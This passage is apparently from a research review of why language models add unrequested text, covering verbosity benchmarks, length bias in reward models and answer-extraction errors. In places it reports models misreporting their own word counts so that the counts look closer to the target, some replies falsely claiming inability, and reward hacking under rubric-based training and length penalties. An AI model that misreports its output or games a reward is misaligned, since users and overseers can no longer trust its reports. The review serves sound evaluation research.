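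Models in the same family can add similar amounts to one kind of answer and very different amounts to another. Four Gemini Flash and Flash-Lite models from the 2.0 and 2.5 generations added between 40 and 42.5 characters to factual answers, but between 107 and 936 to one-line code. Three Grok models added no more than 4 characters to code, but Grok Code Fast 1, the family's coding model, added 241.5.

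OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5 models differed in where they added unrequested text. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 added fewer than 100 characters when the input was unclear and more than 300 when the answer was one line of code. GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 added at least 190 characters for unclear inputs and fewer than 80 for code. An extractor that worked well on one generation's code answers might therefore need changes for the next.

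Turning on reasoning mode cut DeepSeek-V3.2's YapIndex from 426.2 to 215 but raised Qwen-Plus's from 267.3 to 800.3. It made little difference for most of the other models. These scores don't count the reasoning itself.

*BenchOverflow* (Feiglin, Hutnik and Lapid, 2026) offers another way to test whether models in the same family behave alike. It gave nine models prompts likely to produce very long replies, such as requests for 1,200 trivia questions or an endless poem, and stopped each reply at 5,000 tokens. It then checked whether the prompts that made one model write a lot did the same to another. A correlation of 1 would mean that reply lengths rose and fell together perfectly. Two Llama models reached about 0.7, but the Qwen models reached at most 0.4, and Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, both from Google, only 0.23. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet had correlations of 0.51 and 0.54 with some models from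 other families. Models from the same developer therefore did not always behave alike, although most of the long text in this test was requested.

### Newer models and longer tasks

The published YapBench results cover models from 2025 and earlier. Several 2026 benchmarks include newer models but report only total reply length. Their results can show whether a model family's replies are consistently long or short, but not how much of the text is unrequested.

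Comparing model families is more useful when the prompt sets an explicit length limit. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) gave models a packet of military planning documents and asked for a brief of no more than 3,000 words. The table shows the results for several families.

| Model | Average words | Briefs over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2,333 | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2,392 | 0 of 30 |
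| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,034 | 17 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2,034 | 0 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,654 | 27 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2,090 | 0 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5,239 | 30 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2,435 | 4 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 4,701 | 23 of 30 |

All four families include at least one model that usually or always kept to the limit and one that usually broke it. Model size does not explain these differences either. Anthropic's and DeepSeek's larger models wrote more than their smaller ones, but Google's smaller model, Flash, wrote more than twice as much as its larger one, Pro. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe the two GPT-5.6 models as serving configurations of the same model. Their content scores were nearly identical, but only Luna went over the limit.

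The benchmark program cut every brief at 3,000 words before grading it, so models that exceeded the limit lost the end of their work. The limit also greatly shortened the briefs of models that followed it. GPT-6 Astra averaged 7,084 words without a limit, about three times its average with one, so its short briefs reflect the instruction rather than a natural tendency to write little.

The ranking of models by answer length can reverse between tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the longest briefs of the 20 models in MA-Bench's main comparison. In *RepoEviAgent* (2026), it wrote the shortest answers of five models asked about software projects, averaging 1,260 words. Both tests used the same version of the model, so this is strong evidence against a fixed tendency to write long or short answers.

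The order of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash also depends on the benchmark. Pro added far more than Flash in YapBench, but in *BEAR-Bench* (2026), a test of reasoning about documents and images, Pro's median answer was 3 words and Flash's was 123.

Comparisons between companies are just as unstable. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320 words per legal answer and GPT-5.5 about 990, while practising attorneys averaged 536. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark of research tasks from everyday life and work, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 23,679 characters and Claude Opus 5 only 12,264. The two benchmarks used different tasks and different model versions, and either difference could explain the reversal.

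In YapBench, Qwen's median YapIndex was higher than Llama's or Mistral's. But when *RECOM* (2026) had open models answer questions from Reddit in under 50 words, Qwen and Falcon3 averaged 12 to 15 words, while Mistral, Granite and Llama averaged about 27 to 33. All these averages were within the limit, so the differences do not come from models ignoring it. GPT-5.1 added less than Gemini 2.5 Pro or Flash in YapBench, but it wrote substantially more than Gemini 2.5 in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026), where models did word-association and sentence-completion tasks. GPT-3.5 wrote less than Gemini in both YapBench and the consumer insight study.

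The most consistent result is that people write less than most models. Human answers were the shortest, or nearly so, in the consumer study, and in *Legal Research Bench* only GPT-5.4-mini wrote less than the attorneys. Judging from a reading of the public legal answers, the models' extra length came mostly from headings, background law and step-by-step analysis of undisputed points, while the attorneys stated the conclusion and the main authorities directly. Much of the extra material fits the definition of unrequested content, although a reader who wanted to check the reasoning might need some of it.

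Length alone was a poor guide to quality. Some models that wrote short replies did badly. GPT-5.4-mini passed the fewest legal questions of the 13 models, and in *The Single-File Test* (2026), a comparison of code for web pages, Grok wrote the most compact code and had the weakest overall results. On the software questions in *RepoEviAgent*, Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the shortest answers and had the lowest pass rate, but GLM-5.3-Flash wrote 1.73 times as much as GLM-5.3 and passed 24 percentage points fewer tasks.

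### Prompts, conversations and products

A single sentence in the prompt can change which model gives longer answers. Feiglin and colleagues tested ordinary requests with and without a reminder to be concise and avoid unnecessary elaboration. Without the reminder, Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 647 tokens and Claude Sonnet 310, but with it, Gemini averaged 51 and Claude 112. GPT-5's average fell by a much smaller proportion, from 1,933 tokens to 1,365, but these figures may include hidden reasoning because they come from OpenAI's own token counts.

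With the reminder, the share of Gemini's replies that a judge rated as fully answering the request fell from 93.2 to 54.8 percent. Claude's share fell from 90.2 to 76.8 percent, while GPT-5's rose slightly. Some of the decline could reflect the judge's preference for longer answers, but Gemini's drop of almost 40 percentage points suggests that it cut information users needed as well as padding.

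System prompts have less predictable effects. *A Cross-Model Study of Over-Compliance in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2026) tested four models on 400 prompts that were vague, ambiguous, contradictory or meaningless. A model over-complied if it gave a substantive answer when it should have asked for clarification, declined or deferred. Each model received the prompts under two system-prompt conditions, for 3,200 replies in total. Over-compliance rates ranged from 58.0 to 98.8 percent, and an instruction to seek clarification lowered the rate for only one model, GPT-4.1-mini.

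The study also shows how a test procedure can create an apparent family trait. At first, only Claude Haiku 4.5 seemed to refuse one ambiguous prompt after another. But the prompts had run one after another in the same thread, so earlier exchanges could influence later replies. When Gupta repeated the analysis with a separate session for each prompt, the pattern turned out to be an artifact of the shared thread. Over-compliance remained common in all four models. YapBench avoids this problem by starting a new conversation every time, but its results may not carry over to the middle of a long chat.

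The product a person uses to reach a model also affects the length of its replies. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Not the Same Protector*, used one account of about 120 words from a person who had been hurt in a fight over a personal item. They collected 30 replies from each model through an API (the connection other software uses to call a model), a voice app and a text app. The table gives the median number of words per reply.

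| Model family | API | Voice app | Text app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 276 | 76 | 217 |
| Gemini | 45 | 44 | 404 |
| GPT | 84 | 113 | 118 |
| Grok | 106 | 42 | 388 |

The longest replies came from Claude in the API, GPT in the voice app, and Gemini in the text app. The API and the apps used different model endpoints, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the product. Voice and text are easier to compare because the printed examples from both apps list the same model, such as Grok 4.5. Grok 4.5's replies were about nine times as long in text as in speech.

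Shorter replies make sense in a voice app because listeners cannot skim, but the models also left out advice that users needed. In the text app, all 30 replies from every model told the user to seek medical care. In the voice app, 25 of the 30 replies from each of Claude and Gemini did so, compared with 21 from GPT and only 10 from Grok. GPT's replies were typically about as long in both apps, so lack of space cannot fully explain the missing advice.

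Results from an API don't reliably describe what people see in an app, and answers in the same app can differ between users, as with GPT-6 on ChatGPT's free and Plus plans. Another researcher can test a claim like "GPT is concise" only if it specifies at least the model version, product, instructions and kind of task.

### When users ask for long text

The YapScore cannot fall below zero, so a perfect answer and one that stops halfway both score zero. For users who want long text, stopping early is often a more serious problem than adding unrequested content.

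In *LIFEBENCH*, a benchmark presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested how well 26 models follow length instructions. They combined 360 tasks in English and Chinese with ten lengths, from 16 to 8,192 words (characters for Chinese), and three kinds of limit: "equal to", "at most" and "at least". This gave 10,800 test cases.

The length deviation, LD, is the difference between the actual and requested length as a share of the requested length:

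LD = (actual length − requested length) ÷ requested length

When the user wants an exact length, the researchers convert the deviation into a score from 0 to 100:

score = 100 × e^(5 × LD) if the reply is too short

score = 100 × e^(−2 × LD) if the reply is long enough or too long

If a user asks for 1,000 words, a reply of 800 has a deviation of −0.2 and scores about 37. A reply of 1,200 has a deviation of 0.2 and scores about 67. Zhang and colleagues penalise short replies more heavily than long ones because a user can delete surplus text. That reasoning applies to a person editing an essay, but not to a program that puts the reply in a fixed-size field.

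When asked for an exact length, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, at 75.4, while OpenAI's o1-mini scored 48.3, another large difference within one family. No model consistently scored above 40 when the target was 4,096 words or more.

"At most" limits looked much easier, with 19 models scoring above 90. This may be partly because many of the limits were generous. A model that normally writes 700 words can satisfy a limit of 4,096 without adjusting its length. MA-Bench was a harder test of restraint because its task encouraged models to write far more than the limit allowed.

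Models also misreport how much they have written. Zhang and colleagues asked models to add a word count to their replies. The four models they present as examples exceeded short limits but reported fewer words than they had written, while on long tasks they wrote too little and reported more than they had written. In both cases, the reported count was closer to the target than the actual count.

In a further test, the researchers asked for at least 32,768 words, or fewer if a model's stated maximum was lower. Even in the longest tenth of their replies, only seven models, all from the Claude and Qwen families, consistently reached the target. Some replies from other models falsely stated that the model could not follow the instruction. In *BenchOverflow*, by contrast, replies sometimes began with an apology that a full answer would take too long and an offer of a short version, then ran to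 several thousand tokens.

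## Why models add text nobody asked for

Preference training may reward extra text, models may write more when their uncertainty is high, and developers may want an assistant that explains its answers. These causes can all operate at once, and most studies test only one.

### How preference training can reward length

After instruction tuning, developers usually train a model further on people's choices between replies, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers then fit a reward model to these choices. A reward model takes in a prompt *x* and a reply *y* and returns a single number, *R*. The standard formula turns the numbers for two replies into a probability:

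P(people choose *y*₁ over *y*₂) = e^*R*(*x*, *y*₁) ÷ (e^*R*(*x*, *y*₁) + e^*R*(*x*, *y*₂))

If the first reply scores 2 and the second scores 1, the formula predicts that people will choose the first about 73 percent of the time. Fitting means adjusting the reward model until it gives the recorded choices the highest possible probability. Next, the language model writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring replies more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

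The recorded choices do not include people's reasons. Suppose people chose the longer reply in 60 of 100 pairs, perhaps because it often contained more useful information. A reward model that ignored the content and gave the longer reply a bonus of 0.41 would predict this rate and fit the data better than guessing. The bonus is small, but the language model can get it on any prompt by writing more.

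In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of RLHF's benefit came from longer replies. They trained Llama-7B models on three sets of preferences. To separate better replies from longer ones, they compared replies of similar length from before and after training. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that scored only how close a reply came to a target length. The win rates below compare each trained model with the same model before RLHF.

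| Preferences | Average tokens, before and after | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (human choices) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack (upvotes on technical answers) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD (automatically generated) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Training for length alone worked about as well as training with the reward model. However, the win rates came from simulated annotators built on OpenAI models, which may have favoured long replies. Length-only training must also have changed the content of the replies, because on WebGPT it gave an average of 118 tokens and a win rate of 56 percent, while picking the longest of eight replies from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of only 48 percent.

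The researchers then rebalanced the WebGPT choices so that longer replies had no advantage. The correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13, but the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 percent. That is barely better than guessing, which suggests the model had learned little except length.

By 2024, researchers had found the same tendency in models trained directly on preferences without a separate reward model, according to *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026). Careful data selection does not always remove it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model's scores correlated with length at 0.533, even though the training data contained no explicit preference for long replies.

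Reward models can pick up other shortcuts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists paragraph breaks and exclamation marks, as in "Sure!", among the features that can raise a score. This could help explain opening pleasantries, which add little length.

### Newer reward models

A correlation between reward and length doesn't necessarily show a bias toward length, because longer replies are sometimes better. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by using school mathematics, where a solution can become longer without becoming more or less correct. They had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct attempt each GSM8K problem 100 times and picked one correct and one incorrect solution. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be much longer. The incorrect solutions averaged 184 words, the correct ones 171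 and the rewritten ones 477.

Five reward models scored the solutions. The table shows how often each one scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
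| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

A reward model that ignored length would have the same percentage in both columns. DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, did no better than guessing when the solutions were about equally long, but it usually picked the correct one when it was much longer. The four newer models picked the correct solution less often when it was much longer. Their developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues conclude that this can overcorrect.

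The experiment includes no long incorrect solutions, so it doesn't directly test whether padding can make a wrong answer win. The "concise" solutions are ordinary worked solutions, so the results may not apply to one-word answers. A fairly small model wrote the long versions, and some may have contained new mistakes or clumsy repetition that deserved a lower score.

The newer reward models seem to give lower scores to heavily padded mathematics, but they do not score short replies higher in general. On RewardBench2, a varied set of prompts and replies, all five reward models tended to give longer replies higher scores, with correlations between length and score from 0.27 to 0.61. But those figures pool replies to different prompts and do not hold quality fixed. When the researchers compared 64 replies to the same everyday request, the average correlation was 0.17 for DeBERTa and between −0.06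 and 0.13 for the newer models, which suggests that the newer models have at most a mild preference for length among ordinary replies.

Even a mild preference for longer replies can have a large effect if a model trains on it for long enough. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard training with a reward model doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's replies on one chat benchmark, from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A corrected method raised the model's score from 77.2 to 92.8 while keeping the average length almost unchanged, at 1,178 tokens. The gains in rated quality therefore do not depend on longer replies.

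Some researchers replace the single reward with a rubric, a weighted checklist for each prompt. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and scientific questions. All the criteria in their data had positive weights, and the gains were concentrated in criteria that check whether something is present. Under such a checklist, an answer can gain points for an additional fact and usually loses none for an irrelevant paragraph.

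Judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's replies also became less concise, less relevant and less factually correct. The evidence that the rubric's criteria made the replies longer is only correlational.

### Uncertainty about the answer

A person who is unsure of an answer may hedge, repeat the question or offer several guesses. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) found similar behaviour in language models and named it verbosity compensation. They define it as responding to a prompt that asks for a concise answer with one that could be shorter without losing information.

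One study tested 14 models on five question-answering datasets, using only questions with reference answers of one to three tokens. The prompt told the models to answer as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. Any reply longer than three tokens counted as verbose.

Every model gave some verbose replies on every dataset. Llama-3-70B had the lowest average rate of verbose replies, 13.6 percent. The table shows six other models. The recall gap is the average recall of a model's concise replies minus the average recall of its verbose ones.

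| Model | Verbose replies, average | Range across datasets | Recall gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 18.2% | 9.2–28.5% | 8.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.5% | 13.0–35.9% | 9.3 |
| GPT-4o | 29.4% | 15.0–50.4% | 15.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32.5% | 17.2–68.5% | 11.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 36.7% | 22.4–52.2% | 13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 53.6% | 41.4–63.8% | 14.7 |

Two of the paper's headline figures are misleading. The 50.4 percent it reports for "GPT-4" is GPT-4o's rate on its worst dataset. It also reports an average of 74.19 percent for Mistral-7B, but the model's rates on the five datasets average 53.6 percent.

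Across all models and datasets, verbose replies had about 12 points lower recall, even though recall scoring favors long replies, since adding words to a reply can never lower its recall.

The researchers also measured uncertainty in four models and found that it rose with reply length in all of them. For the three open models, they used perplexity, which is high when a model assigned low probabilities to the words it wrote. For the commercial model, they measured how much several replies to the same question differed.

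Based on a few examples, Zhang and colleagues suggest how uncertainty can lengthen a model's answer. When a model was uncertain, no informative word stood out as the likely first token. The model instead began with a safer word, such as one from the question, and then needed more words to finish the sentence.

The mechanism is plausible, but the researchers' choice of questions probably inflates the recall gap. Every reference answer is short, so a minimal correct answer is nearly always short too, while a wrong answer can be any length. If the reference is "Emma" and a model replies "The Mystery of Edwin Drood", the reply counts as both verbose and wrong, although it contains no unrequested content.

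Measures of uncertainty can also change with length alone. *U-Space* (2026) lengthened models' reasoning while keeping the question and answer the same and adding no information that should have changed the models' certainty. The uncertainty estimates still changed. Some rose and others fell, depending on how they combined the values for individual tokens.

### Whether extra text causes errors

Hard questions could lead to both long replies and wrong answers, even if the length itself doesn't cause the errors. In *U-Space*, the median incorrect piece of reasoning was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median correct one, depending on the benchmark. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) points out that longer text may reflect either more effort or more verbosity.

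Length is also a poor guide to whether a particular answer is right. *Pinocchio* (2026) tested length as a predictor of correctness, and it scored 0.566 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Experiments that vary reply length give better evidence. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025), researchers asked a model for biographies of different lengths. Factual precision, the share of stated facts that are true, fell from about 94.5 percent at 100 words to 90.5 percent at about 500. But a longer biography has to include lesser-known facts, so length itself may not have caused the extra errors.

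*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports a much larger benefit from short replies. Hakim tested 31 models on 1,485 benchmark problems and selected the 115 on which small models did better than large ones. Seven models then answered these problems with an ordinary prompt and with one that asked for a brief reply. With the brief prompt, the median reply from the four large models fell from 197 to 78 tokens, and their accuracy rose from 40.2 to 66.5 percent. The three small models' accuracy fell by 3.1 points. When the prompt asked for only the answer, the large models scored 61.7 percent, which suggests a little working still helped.

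This result is hard to interpret because of how the problems were chosen. If researchers pick problems that large models failed on with one prompt, the same models will tend to do better with almost any other prompt, since some of the original failures were bad luck.

The prompts differed in more than length. On multiple-choice problems, the brief prompt asked for a letter but the ordinary prompt did not, and the program marked a reply wrong if it could not find an answer. The table shows how many more points the small models scored than the large ones.

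| Dataset | Ordinary prompt | Brief prompt | Did only the brief prompt ask for a letter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 71.4 | 18.8 | Yes |
| CommonsenseQA | 56.0 | 21.6 | Yes |
| MMLU-STEM | 27.3 | −15.9 | Yes |
| GSM8K | 13.1 | −7.7 | No |
| BoolQ | 23.5 | 24.3 | No |

The three largest changes came where the requested format also changed. On BoolQ, where the ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", the gap did not shrink. Hakim checked 200 replies by hand and found that answers were extracted correctly from 98.5 percent of them, but extraction could still fail much more often on problems selected because large models scored badly on them. The change on GSM8K suggests some benefit from brevity, although it is based on only 13 problems.

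In other experiments, asking for brevity made answers worse. *Phare* (2025) compared neutral system prompts with ones such as "Answer the question briefly". The concise prompts reduced models' resistance to misinformation by up to 20 percent, and the effect was statistically significant in 11 of 17 models. Explaining why a claim is false takes some space. When Feiglin and colleagues reminded Gemini to be concise, its replies also became less complete.

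Lamparth and colleagues imposed brevity during training instead. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a reward model and subtracted a penalty for each token:

new reward = original reward − λ × (number of tokens ÷ 100)

They set the penalty weight λ to 0, 4 or 8. With the penalty, replies became shorter, but the model answered fewer open factual questions correctly and expressed more confidence. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU stayed the same. Neither accuracy nor confidence changed when λ was 0, so the penalty caused the change. The researchers think that once training stopped rewarding length, the model learned to get higher reward by expressing more confidence.

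The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* compared models that take in both images and text. One model wrote two to three times as many tokens as a concise model without organising them as reasoning, and it was less accurate in every category of task. Another wrote out its reasoning and had an advantage on some tasks, but the advantage was smaller at 4 billion parameters than at 2 billion. The models also differed in training, so the differences in accuracy may not be due to length alone.

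The experiments fit better with hard questions causing both long replies and errors than with verbosity causing most of the errors. Shortening replies does not reliably improve accuracy, as it should if verbosity were the main cause. Padding can probably be cut without much loss, but a general instruction to be brief can also remove intermediate steps, corrections and necessary details.

### The assistant's default role

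Some extra text can help users of chat assistants. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants judged whether a model's replies were correct. When a reply was wrong, they had an estimated 54 percent chance of noticing if it was medium-length, compared with 25 percent if it was short and 31 percent if it was long. A developer who wants users to catch mistakes therefore has a reason to train a model to explain its answers, but not at great length.

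An assistant that acts as a teacher will explain even more. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026) found that each additional 100 words in a tutoring reply was associated with about 20 percent lower odds that the student showed understanding. Concrete elaboration was associated with greater understanding, even after accounting for length. The study did not vary length experimentally, so confused students may have received longer explanations. It provides clearer evidence for specific explanations than for short ones.

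These findings give developers reasons to want explanations, but they do not show that developers trained models to provide them, or that such training is why models add unrequested text. A teaching role would explain why a model adds instructions to a one-line command for a beginner, but it cannot easily explain why a model repeats the question or summarizes a two-sentence answer.

An assistant may also try to cover several readings of a vague request, as in the YapBench replies to the prompt "42". These replies can look like the lists of guesses in verbosity compensation, but the cause is different. The prompt "42" doesn't make clear what the user wants, whereas a model that answers a clear question about a costume in a story with "Pig, donkey, rabbit" lacks information about the answer. Rewording the prompt can fix only the first problem.

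Product system prompts are another possible cause. A company that expects people, not programs, to read the replies may ask for a friendly tone, headings or an offer of further help. The differences that Lee and colleagues found between apps and APIs are consistent with this but do not isolate the effect of the system prompt. Borisov and colleagues observed unrequested text without using any system prompts, so system prompts cannot be the only cause.

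### Telling the causes apart

Preference training, a teaching role and system prompts should mainly cause different models or products to add different amounts of text when answering the same question. Two developers with different reward models should produce models that add different amounts, and one developer's models may also differ if it changes its reward model between generations. This fits the large differences within some model families better than a fixed company style does. The same causes can also make a model add more to some kinds of answer than to others. For example, if raters like explanations beside code but not beside dates, a model may learn to explain only code.

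The uncertainty explanation mainly predicts that the same model will add more text to some questions than to others. GPT-4o's rate of verbose replies ranged from 15.0 percent on one dataset to 50.4 percent on another. This fits the prediction, but the datasets also differed in subject and in the length of the source text. Uncertainty is a poor explanation for the extra text in YapBench's factual category, because the questions were so easy.

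To separate the effects of uncertainty and difficulty, researchers could collect two sets of questions of equal size, one that only model A answers reliably and one that only model B does. If uncertainty causes the extra text, each model should write more on the set it answers less reliably. If some questions simply lead to longer answers, both models should write more on the same questions.

Researchers could train copies of one model with reward models that differ only in how they treat length. Each copy would answer vague and clear versions of the same questions, with and without a chat system prompt. Differences between the copies would show the effect of preference training, while differences within each copy's answers would show the effects of the system prompt and of vague wording.

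To find out whether extra text causes errors, the researchers could also supply the first words of each reply, choosing at random between a restatement of the question and a bare "Answer:". Every question would appear in both conditions, so difficulty could not explain a difference in accuracy. People would have to mark the answers, so that a failure to extract an answer automatically is not counted as a model error.

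## How answer extractors misread long replies

An extraction failure occurs when the extractor finds no answer in a reply, or takes text that the model did not give as its answer. The extractor can record that it found nothing. But when it takes the wrong text, the result looks like an ordinary mistake by the model, and an evaluator may discover the problem only by reading the replies.

Suppose a model has to work out how much Mia spends on four notebooks at $3 each and a $6 pen. It replies: "The notebooks cost 4 × 3 = 12 dollars. With the pen, that makes 18. #### 18. If she pays with a 20-dollar note, she gets 2 dollars back." The sentence about change is unrequested content. GSM8K's reference solutions put "####" before the final answer, and a prompt can ask the model to do the same.

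| Extractor | What it takes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First number | 4 | Wrong |
| First number after an equals sign | 12 | Wrong |
| Last number | 2 | Wrong |
| Number after "####" | 18 | Right |
| Contents of `\boxed{}` | Nothing | No answer |
| JSON parser | Nothing | No answer |
| Language model told to find the final answer | 18 | Right, if it makes no mistake |

If the model had left out both the marker and the last sentence, the last-number rule would have extracted the correct answer and the "####" rule would have found nothing.

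### Searching by position

Extractors for multiple-choice questions often try several patterns in order. The standard code for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options, first looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If that fails, a later step takes the last such letter that stands alone. If a reply that reaches this step ends with "I hope this helps!", the extractor records the pronoun "I" as a choice of the ninth option.

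The later steps matter more often for some models than for others. *ABCD* (2026), which adapted these patterns, found that the first one matched more than 95 percent of replies from most models, but only about 70 to 80 percent from two DeepSeek models.

A rule that takes the last option mentioned can also penalise a model for explaining its choice. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, fine-tuned several models to reason in Greek. They told the models to write "The answer is" and a letter on a separate line, but their scorer searched the whole reply and kept the last option it found. If a model gave the right letter and then explained why the other options were wrong, the scorer recorded one of those instead.

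Answer extractors can misread long replies, and models that wrote less avoided this error. In one test, the error gave a fine-tuned model a false advantage of 29.8 percentage points, which the researchers at first believed was real. The advantage disappeared when they changed the scorer to read the requested line first.

### Searching for a marker or parsing JSON

A marker rule searches for a fixed string and extracts the text that follows. Common markers are "####", "Final answer:" and `\boxed{}`, a command in the typesetting language LaTeX that draws a box around an expression. Extra text elsewhere in the reply doesn't cause errors, but the rule can miss the answer if the marker changes slightly. For example, a search for "Final answer:" will miss "The final answer is 18".

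*BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard et al., 2026) measured such failures in replies from 36 open models on 15 benchmarks. The models could reason first but were instructed to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. The table gives the percentage of replies in which the program found no answer. The MATH benchmark has harder problems than GSM8K.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
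| Llama-3 1B | 28.1% | 84.9% |
| Llama-3 3B | 1.3% | 20.2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 1.2% | 18.5% |
| Llama-3 70B | 25.4% | 92.1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.2% | 5.2% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 0.6% | 6.3% |

Some of these replies may have reached the 2,048-token limit before the final line, but this is unlikely to explain why the 70B model failed five times as often on MATH as the 8B model. Across all the mathematics benchmarks, the marker rule lowered the 70B model's score by 30.4 points and its rank by an average of 13 places.

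Extra text can also lower a score when it follows a correctly written marker. On questions about a supplied passage, the program found an answer in almost every Gemma-3 27B reply, yet the model's score was 28.7 points too low. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues attribute such losses largely to wordy answers that followed the format but did not match the reference. They compared answers with references using ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. If the reference is "Paris" and the model writes "Final answer: Paris, the capital of France", precision is 1/5 and recall is 1, so the F-score is 1/3. With a pass mark of 0.5, the answer counts as wrong.

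Sometimes the prompt writer causes the failure. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) illustrated the answer format with the first of the traditional Chinese ordinals. Mistral-Large copied this and labelled its answers with Chinese ordinals instead of A to D, but added no unrequested content. It scored 58.2 percent, the lowest of the models tested. When the researchers reworded the prompt to name the four letters, it scored 83.9 percent, the highest.

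A JSON parser is stricter than a marker rule because it reads the whole reply as data. If "Here is the JSON:" or a code fence comes before the object, the parser fails at the first character. An extractor can keep only the text from the first opening brace to the last closing brace, which removes a greeting and a sign-off. But if the model adds a second JSON object as an example, the extracted text contains both objects and the text between them, and the parser fails again.

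Constrained decoding can block text that would break the format, but valid JSON can still hold a wrong answer. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) tested checkers on 500 incorrect tool calls (JSON instructions for another program). A checker that looked only at field names accepted 437. Checking the tool and argument values as well reduced this to 187. Rejecting extra fields reduced it to 124, and only an exact comparison rejected all 500.

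### The same replies under different rules

Verma isolated the effect of extraction by having Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 GSM8K test problems once and scoring the saved replies with three rules.

| Rule | Marked correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after "####" | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Phrase or equals sign, then last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The marker rule missed some answers because the model continued after the marker or gave its final value later. The third rule looked for "answer is", "final answer" or an equals sign, and took the last number only if it found none of these. It often extracted a number from a step in the calculation. The last-number rule got at least 472 replies right that the third rule got wrong, so in each of those replies one of the three patterns must have matched the wrong value.

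Nobody labelled the replies by hand, so the experiment doesn't show which score is closest to the model's true accuracy. The last-number rule gave the highest score on these replies, but it would do badly on a model that often ends its replies by working out the change from a 20-dollar note.

An extractor cannot find the final answer if the reply hits its token limit before the model writes it. In Verma's separate test of token limits, accuracy rose from almost zero at 8 tokens to 92.04 percent at 512, where only 3 percent of replies reached the limit. In another run, raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed seven final answers and corrected none. The average reply grew by only three tokens, because most replies had already ended before the lower limit.

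Extra words around a short label can also change a ranking. Arora, Avaiya and colleagues (2026) introduced an evaluation library called AuditKIT in *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems*. In one study, they asked three models to label the sentiment of 100 texts, with at most 300 tokens per reply. They scored the replies twice, first by comparing each whole reply with the reference label, then by extracting the label with a pattern and comparing only that.

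| Model | Whole reply | After extraction |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93% | 93% |
| Llama-2-13B | 58% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 90% | 96% |

Extraction moved Qwen from second place to first and almost eliminated Llama-2's deficit. Arora and colleagues caution that the differences after extraction are not statistically significant, so these scores don't establish a new ranking. They tested significance using only the total scores because they had not kept the results for individual texts. Llama-2's 33-point rise is still strong evidence that its low score came mostly from the wording around its labels.

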